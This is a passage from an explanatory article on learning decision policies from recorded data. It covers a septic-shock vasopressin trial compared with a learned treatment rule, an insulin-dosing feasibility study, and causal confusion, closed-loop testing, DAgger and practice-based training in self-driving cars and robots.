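- Under the higher-threshold strategy, they waited until those drugs reached 0.4.

Every adult who received vasopressors for septic shock entered the trial, and each stayed with the strategy in force when treatment began. Both recorded and unrecorded severity should therefore be similar in the two groups, because the hospitals' monthly schedule was unrelated to when patients fell ill. The analysis compared patients by assigned strategy, regardless of the treatment they received. Doctors knew the assigned strategy and could deviate from it, but the hospitals' electronic ordering system made that strategy the default and prompted doctors who had not ordered vasopressin.

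The trial enrolled 3,959 adults. Europa Press' *Sepsis* (2026) reports no significant differences between the groups in survival or other measures of recovery over 28 days. Cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too little blood, was slightly more common with early treatment. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) also reports that earlier vasopressin did not improve mortality or other outcomes. Ithan Peltan, who led the trial, concluded that doctors can safely wait to see whether a patient gets worse before adding the drug.

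### How large a benefit the trial could have missed

A statistically non-significant result can still be compatible with a useful benefit. Peltan and colleagues had planned for 2,050 patients, which would have given the trial an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 33 to 27.6 per cent. With nearly twice as many patients and the same assumptions, the trial could detect a difference of about 4 percentage points, and a 95 per cent interval would extend about 3 points on either side of the estimate.

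The OVISS odds ratio describes agreement in a given hour, not assignment to a strategy, so it translates only roughly into a prediction for VASSPR. The trial's planners expected about 30 per cent of patients never to need even 0.1 of norepinephrine, and neither strategy would give those patients vasopressin. They also expected 40 per cent of the remaining patients to die. On those figures, an odds ratio of 0.81 would have these consequences:

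| If early vasopressin helped... | Fall in deaths across the trial | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| every patient | 4.5 points | about 90% |
| only patients who reached 0.1 | 3.5 points | about 70% |
| only half of those, because the rest got similar care under both strategies | 1.7 points | under 25% |

The trial is therefore fairly strong evidence against a large benefit from starting early in general, but weak evidence against a small one. The less treatment actually differed between the two groups, the weaker this evidence is. Doctors could override the threshold, and when a patient deteriorates rapidly, the dose may climb from 0.1 to 0.4 within an hour, so both strategies start vasopressin at nearly the same time. These patients are among the most likely to die, so the trial may have changed treatment least in the patients who accounted for most of the deaths.

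The same concern led to a separate pilot study, Cleveland Clinic's *Early Versus Late Adjunctive Vasopressin in Septic Shock*. It uses prompts in the record system to randomise patients to early or standard vasopressin. Its main aim is to test whether the prompts produce two groups that actually start the drug at different doses. The clinic plans to enrol 300 patients at one site and was still recruiting in March 2026.

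### Why the records and the trial might disagree

Hidden confounding is the explanation that needs the fewest extra assumptions. The association OVISS found between agreement with the rule and deaths was modest. A fairly weak hidden factor could account for it, and it lost significance under several reasonable changes to the analysis. OVISS also linked agreement with the rule to less than half the odds of needing dialysis (odds ratio 0.47). An effect that large should have been much easier for a trial to detect than the effect on deaths, and kidney support was VASSPR's main secondary outcome.

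VASSPR tested one threshold for everybody, whereas the OVISS rule chooses a time for each patient. A quarter of the rule's vasopressin starts come at norepinephrine doses above 0.45, later than VASSPR's higher threshold, and the rule never starts the drug in 13 per cent of patients. If early vasopressin lowered mortality by 3 percentage points in 60 per cent of patients and raised it by 4.5 points in the other 40 per cent, the trial would find no average effect, even though a rule that could distinguish the two groups would save lives.

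But tailoring can explain the null result only if the lower threshold's harms to some patients happen to cancel its benefits to others. At least half of the rule's starts come at doses of 0.20 or less, closer to VASSPR's lower threshold than to its higher one. If the rule is right about most of those patients, the lower threshold should have helped them, and it would have to harm the minority considerably to bring the average effect back to zero. OVISS compared its rule with simple ones and found that the simple rules were associated with higher odds of death than usual care. However, the simple rule based on norepinephrine waited for a dose above 0.7, so the comparison did not test a threshold as low as 0.1.

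Differences between the patients probably matter less. The OVISS records, from 2008 to 2023, cover patients who met a formal definition of septic shock. VASSPR enrolled anyone whose doctor ordered vasopressors for suspected septic shock, including patients at small community hospitals. But VASSPR's expected death rate of 33 per cent is within the range of 28 to 43 per cent at the external OVISS hospitals, although VASSPR counted deaths over 28 days and OVISS counted deaths in hospital.

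VASSPR therefore weakens the case that the OVISS association reflects a benefit of earlier vasopressin. It does not refute the rule, because nobody assigned patients to follow it.

### A trial that could tell the explanations apart

A direct test would randomly assign patients, or hospital months, to one of three strategies for starting vasopressin: the learned rule, a norepinephrine threshold of 0.1, or a norepinephrine threshold of 0.4. Staff would record the norepinephrine dose at which each patient actually started vasopressin.

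| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Hidden confounding | Deaths are similar under all three strategies, although patients clearly started vasopressin at different doses |
| Individual tailoring | Fewer patients die under the rule than under either threshold |
| Weak separation in VASSPR | Fewer patients die with the 0.1 threshold once doctors follow it closely |
| Different patients | The rule helps patients like those in the OVISS records but not the other patients in the trial |

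Such a trial would need about 1,500 patients for each strategy to detect a fall in mortality from 40 to 35 per cent, if doctors always followed the assigned strategy. If the strategies changed care in only half of the patients, it would need about 6,000 for each. When doctors may override a rule, its effect also depends on whether they choose to follow it, so the trial would measure the rule and the doctors' response to it together.

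A cheaper first step would be to apply the OVISS rule retrospectively to the patients in VASSPR. Peltan and colleagues plan to make the data available to other researchers on request. Analysts could use each patient's condition before the two strategies diverged to predict whether the rule would start vasopressin early or late. If tailoring matters, the lower threshold should have helped patients predicted to start early and harmed or not helped those predicted to start late. Analysts could also repeat the original comparison between patients whose treatment agreed with the rule and those whose treatment did not. If agreement was still associated with fewer deaths, but random assignment to a strategy closer to the rule was not, confounding would be the likely reason.

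The trial data could also improve the next learned rule. The monthly switch works as an instrumental variable, like the alternating consultants in the earlier drug example. It adds many patients who start norepinephrine early at low doses, which is rare in ordinary records.

### Giving patients the learned doses

A feasibility trial published in 2023 tested RL-DITR, a system trained on hospital records to adjust insulin doses for people with type 2 diabetes. Sixteen patients received doses based on its recommendations. Their average daily blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, and none had severe hypoglycaemia, a dangerous fall in blood glucose that too much insulin can cause.

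In this trial, unlike in OVISS and VASSPR, the policy's advice determined what patients received. But the trial had no comparison group. Blood glucose often improves in hospital, where staff control meals and check doses every day, so some of the fall might have happened under ordinary care. None of the 16 patients had severe hypoglycaemia, but with so few patients, the true rate could still be as high as 17 per cent.

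Recommendations for insulin are also easier to test than those for vasopressin. Glucose responds within hours, and staff measure it several times a day in every patient, so a small trial can show whether doses are roughly right. A policy meant to prevent deaths from septic shock produces only one result per patient, often weeks later and after many other treatments. This is why VASSPR could enrol almost 4,000 people and still not rule out a small benefit.

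## Driving and robot policies in situations the recordings lack

Vehicle makers can record far more decisions than hospitals can, and they can test a learned policy in a simulator before it carries passengers. But most driving is uneventful, so another thousand hours of recordings mostly repeats situations already in the log. Good drivers also keep to their lane, so their logs contain few examples of getting back into it. A policy that drifts towards the kerb therefore has little to copy, and its small errors can compound.

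### Cars that stop and stay stopped

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, measured how a driving policy trained by behavior cloning changes as its dataset grows. In a simulated town, they recorded 100 hours of driving by a program that knew the exact position of every vehicle and pedestrian. In their NoCrash test, a trip succeeds if the policy reaches its destination in time without a significant collision.

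A policy cloned from 10 hours of this data completed 97 per cent of trips when the town was empty and 42 per cent in dense traffic. In a new town with new weather, those figures fell to 90 and 24 per cent. Training on 50 or 100 hours often gave worse results than training on 10, especially in dense traffic and unfamiliar conditions. The extra hours added little variety. The policies also reacted better to common car models and colours than to rare ones.

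Some cars stopped, for instance at a red light, and never set off again. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem, and it caused more trips to fail as the amount of data increased. Suppose a log has ten lines per second and a driver waits 30 seconds at a red light. The driver stays stopped in 299 of those 300 lines and accelerates in the last. A policy that never moves again after stopping would match 99.7 per cent of the lines, and ten times as many recordings with the same proportions would not change that percentage.

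The team reduced the problem by also training the network to estimate the car's speed from the camera image, which made it rely more on visual cues such as traffic lights. In the empty new town, this raised the success rate from 66 to 90 per cent, but some cars still got stuck.

### When extra information misleads

The inertia problem is a case of *causal confusion*, in which a policy treats something that accompanies the expert's action as the reason for it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera that can see a brake light on the dashboard. The light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so a cloned policy can predict braking from the light alone. On the road, the light stays off until the policy brakes, so a policy that relies on it doesn't start braking. If the dashboard is masked during training, the policy has to learn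 to brake in response to a pedestrian ahead.

The records here include an effect of the action, which is almost the reverse of the hidden confounding in the drug example, where the records omit a cause of the action. Testing on a held-out part of the log does not expose the error, because the light and the braking also occur together there.

De Haan and colleagues gave cloned policies the previous action as an extra input in five simulated tasks. In the video game Pong, the policy with this input predicted the expert's moves better on held-out data but scored lower when it played. A much larger dataset made up for the lost performance in only some of the tasks. They also cite an earlier experiment in the game Grand Theft Auto V, where a policy that could see the car's recent path predicted held-out driving better than one that could not, but drove about half as far and had nearly twice as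 many collisions.

One remedy for policies that rely on misleading inputs is to train a single network that can use or ignore each input, then run it with different combinations of inputs and keep those that earn the highest return. For the one-legged Hopper robot, this search took only tens of episodes. But it requires running the policies, which is impossible with only a fixed log. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) avoids that step by assuming the misleading input is always the previous action.

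Nobody has found a general offline fix. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) reports that no fix for one form of the problem has yet worked on another. It also describes a case in which the shortcut is the exact solution to the imitation task, so more data cannot remove it.

### Replayed logs and closed-loop tests

The easiest way to test a driving policy is to replay a log, give the policy each recorded moment, and compare its plan with what the driver did. The policy's mistakes never affect its later inputs, because every input comes from the human's drive. In a *closed-loop* test, the policy's actions move the car, and the next image shows the view from the car's new position.

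Scoring a driving model's plans from logged images can give very different results from testing it in closed loop. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested leading driving models on 269 turns in three simulators that reconstruct real streets. On NAVSIM, a popular benchmark that scores plans made from logged images, four of the models succeeded on 86 to 95 per cent of turns. In closed loop, the same models passed 9 to 68 per cent, depending on the model and simulator, even though the rules were more lenient. Recorded human drives passed 88 to 100 per cent.

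Small errors caused many of these failures. When the team rotated a car by 4 degrees as it entered a junction, models failed between a fifth and a third of the turns they otherwise passed. Correcting the direction of a model's plans, typically by less than 2 degrees, fixed about half of the failed turns the team tested.

A policy can also become safer while matching the recordings less closely. *CriticalScenes* (2026) trained a planner on synthetic dangerous scenes. The paths the planner chose then strayed further from the recorded ones, but its collision rate in a separate closed-loop test of dangerous encounters fell from 52.7 to 28.2 per cent.

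In closed-loop tests where the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements, a car that sets off later than the human did can be hit from behind by a recorded car that cannot brake (*Lao Siji*, 2026). *Apollo World* (2026) reports that 92.3 per cent of ordinary scenes passed a collision check with replayed traffic and 98.9 per cent passed when the traffic could react. In a set of scenes with recorded conflicts, reactive traffic raised the pass rate from zero to 93.7 per cent. Many of the collisions under replay were therefore artificial, but simulated drivers who give way too readily would hide dangerous driving by the car being tested.

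### Adding rewards to recorded driving

Codevilla, de Haan and their colleagues trained their policies by behavioral cloning. A well-known study from Waymo, the self-driving car company, combined logs of human driving with rewards and training in a simulator. Because of the simulator training, the method is closely related to offline reinforcement learning but is not an example of it.

*Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) used logs of more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. A classifier ranked the segments by how likely an existing planner was to crash or nearly crash in them. The new policy was trained among replayed traffic to imitate the human drivers, and it lost reward for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the edge of the road. The table compares it with other methods trained on the hardest tenth of the segments.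 A failure is a collision or leaving the road.

| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of segments | Failures, all segments | Distance covered, relative to the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation with practice in the simulator | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation plus reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

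On the hardest segments, the combined method failed 38 per cent less often than the best method based on imitation alone. Across all segments, it had no advantage and covered less distance. Some of its safety may therefore come from driving more slowly, although Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress increased the distance without much loss of safety. Replayed traffic may have made the method look worse than it was. In 15 of 40 sampled failures, another vehicle hit the policy's car because the car had departed from the log, compared with 6 of 40 for imitation with practice.

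The choice of training data mattered almost as much as the method. A policy cloned from all the segments failed on 9.74 per cent of the hardest segments. Cloning only the hardest tenth cut the failure rate to 5.79 per cent, but cloning only the hardest hundredth left too few examples, and the rate rose to 7.66 per cent.

In *From Imitation to Optimization*, Guillen-Perez (2025) tested strictly offline reinforcement learning. He trained a cloned policy and a CQL policy with the same network design on about 200,000 recorded scenarios from Waymo's public dataset, then ran both in closed loop on 1,000 new scenarios.

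| | Behaviour cloning | CQL |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.3% | 54.4% |
| Collision | 31.1% | 4.1% |
| Left the road | 0.7% | 0.0% |

Offline reinforcement learning compares much better with cloning here than in the video-game experiments described earlier, where cloning beat CQL on unfamiliar levels. One possible reason is that the reward here scored progress, comfort and the time to a possible collision at every step. The clone was also a weak baseline because it had overfitted its training data. In at least 41 per cent of scenarios, the CQL policy neither succeeded nor crashed nor left the road, so much of its safety may have come from driving in ways that kept it from reaching the goal.

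The 1,000 scenarios were not a selection of rare events. *CoIRL-AD* (2025) reports that adding reinforcement learning to imitation on fixed logs brought larger gains on rare and difficult scenes, but it chose those scenes because its baseline model had done badly on them. Some of the baseline's errors were due to chance, so almost any different model would tend to look better on those scenes.

### Demonstrations by people of different skill

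Robots often learn from people who steer them remotely, and these operators differ in skill. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compared six offline methods on five simulated and three real tasks, using demonstrations of varying quality. Policies generally did better with data from one skilled operator than with a larger set from operators of mixed skill. Offline reinforcement learning performed well on mixed data generated by machines but poorly on human data, where cloning did better.

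In robot-arm experiments by Kumar and colleagues, errors in the data helped CQL. The experiments used a scripted expert, so their results may not carry over to human data. People hesitate and use different techniques, which may make their good and bad actions harder to compare.

The best cloned policies in the study by Mandlekar and colleagues used a memory of recent observations, the same kind of input that misled the driving policies. A person's next movement depends partly on what they were already trying to do, so recent history can be a real cause of the action as well as a misleading shortcut. It is also still unclear how to use recordings of mixed quality. *ALIGN* (2026) notes that which segments to imitate is an open question even for today's large robot models.

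### Labelling the learner's own mistakes

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, collects the data that a good driver's log lacks. Ross and colleagues introduced it in the paper whose bound on copying errors appeared in the second section, and tested it on a racing game and Super Mario Bros. It works in a loop:

1. Train a policy on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the policy act, perhaps sharing control with the expert at first.
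3. Ask the expert for the right action in each state the policy reached.
4. Add these labels to all the earlier data, retrain and repeat.

Suppose the car in the earlier example waits at a green light for eight seconds, and the expert labels those 80 lines "accelerate". A rule of always staying stopped now matches only 299 of 380 lines, or 79 per cent, so the network can do much better by using the colour of the light. DAgger therefore supplies missing coverage and breaks false associations that the policy's own behaviour exposes. It does not correct the expert's mistakes, and it cannot help a policy respond to something its sensors miss.

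Gao and colleagues applied DAgger to the lane-keeping model of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The original model passed 19 per cent of turns in one simulator. Training on recorded drives raised this to 51 per cent, and DAgger raised it to 76 per cent. In two simulators not used for training, the final model passed 56 and 47 per cent of turns. Without the labels from states that the policy had reached itself, the three results were 9 to 15 percentage points lower.

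Staged errors were less useful. The team pushed the car off course, recorded its return and trained the model on these recoveries. The model then recovered from 23 of 27 staged errors, compared with 14 for a model trained equally long without the new data. But it did no better on turns it drove by itself, perhaps because its own errors differed from the staged ones.

A policy does not always need recordings of recovery to get back on course. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) describes a behavior-cloned policy that sometimes returned to the road without any. However, the simulated roads had no other traffic, and small random changes to the starting positions during data collection may have provided some examples of correction.

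### Learning from drivers who take over

When a human supervises a self-driving car, each takeover by the driver provides a correction. For *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) collected 11,162 such takeovers from vehicles in three Chinese cities. About 36 per cent involved navigation, 34 per cent lane changes and 22 per cent obstacle avoidance.

Takeovers are biased examples, because drivers often step in late or when the car's plan was reasonable. A policy cloned from them learns to react equally late, and more takeovers of the same kind would teach the same delay. Ren and colleagues therefore generated alternatives to each recorded path, including some that started the driver's correction earlier, in half-second steps. A second network scored the alternatives. When one scored clearly higher than the recorded path, it replaced that path as the training target for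 the last six seconds before the takeover.

In closed-loop tests on reconstructed real scenes, the original model succeeded 70.9 per cent of the time. Copying the takeovers directly raised this to 75.3 per cent, and using the adjusted targets raised it to 81.6 per cent. Some of the earlier corrections would have taken the car off the road, and the scoring network that has to reject them learned from the same imperfect logs.

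### Practice on the robot

Robots can also improve through their own attempts. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the company Physical Intelligence that controls robot arms using camera images and written instructions. Its training begins with offline reinforcement learning on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. A second network predicts how many steps remain until the task succeeds, and these predictions are used to judge whether an action helped more than expected. The policy learns from actions labeled good or bad and is then run with the "good" label.

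The robot next practises a particular task. People judge whether each attempt succeeded and sometimes take over to correct it, and the model retrains on all the data collected so far. Each round of training is offline, but the dataset grows between rounds to include the policy's own mistakes.

After this practice, the robot made more than twice as many espressos per hour, and folded more than twice as many varied items of laundry, as a version that had only offline training and demonstrations. Its failure rate also roughly halved. In another test, the robot at first often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts without human corrections, it folded the shirt properly 97 per cent of the time. Amin and colleagues think corrections alone would not be enough, because they interrupt the robot, vary in quality and do little to make it faster.

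In October 2026, Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service that lets customers adapt the company's latest models with data from their own robots. Data from one robot may also fill gaps in another's. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026) reports that the company's π0.7 model folded clothes with two industrial arms, although all its folding demonstrations came from much smaller robots. The model had already learned other tasks on the industrial arms, so only the combination of task and robot was new.

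### Real machines or simulators

A robot can make 1,200 attempts to correct one fault in folding shirts because a badly folded shirt does little harm, but a car cannot practise a dangerous merge that way. A single failure can also destroy a robot's parts or the whole machine, Yao Maoqing of the Chinese robot maker AgiBot said in July 2026, according to Dong (董) in *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年*. Supervised driving is a safer way to collect corrections, but it depends on an alert driver.

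Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, argues that robots should learn first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning in simulators built from real scenes. Some driving systems already use a similar approach. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) describes a policy that trained in simulators made from recorded drives and then ran in a real driver-assistance system. *DriveZero* (2026) uses logs only to set up scenes and destinations, so its policy has no human driving to copy. Its developers ran the policy on a small fleet and demonstrated it on a crowded city road. The demonstration shows that the policy can handle such a road, but doesn't measure how often it would fail there.

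Practice in simulation is safe but takes a lot of computation. *OPTED* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning needs a very large number of steps and that the simulator must render new camera images for each one. DAgger needs far fewer steps, but it requires an expert, which may be another program, to label them.

Simulators also introduce their own biases. Gao and colleagues found that five models passed an average of 64 per cent of turns in the simulator their developers had used, but only 36 per cent in the other two. Moving to a real road changes the environment again. A simulator built from recordings also has the same gaps as the recordings, as did the learned models in the second section, so training in it can teach a policy the wrong response to a situation the recordings lack.
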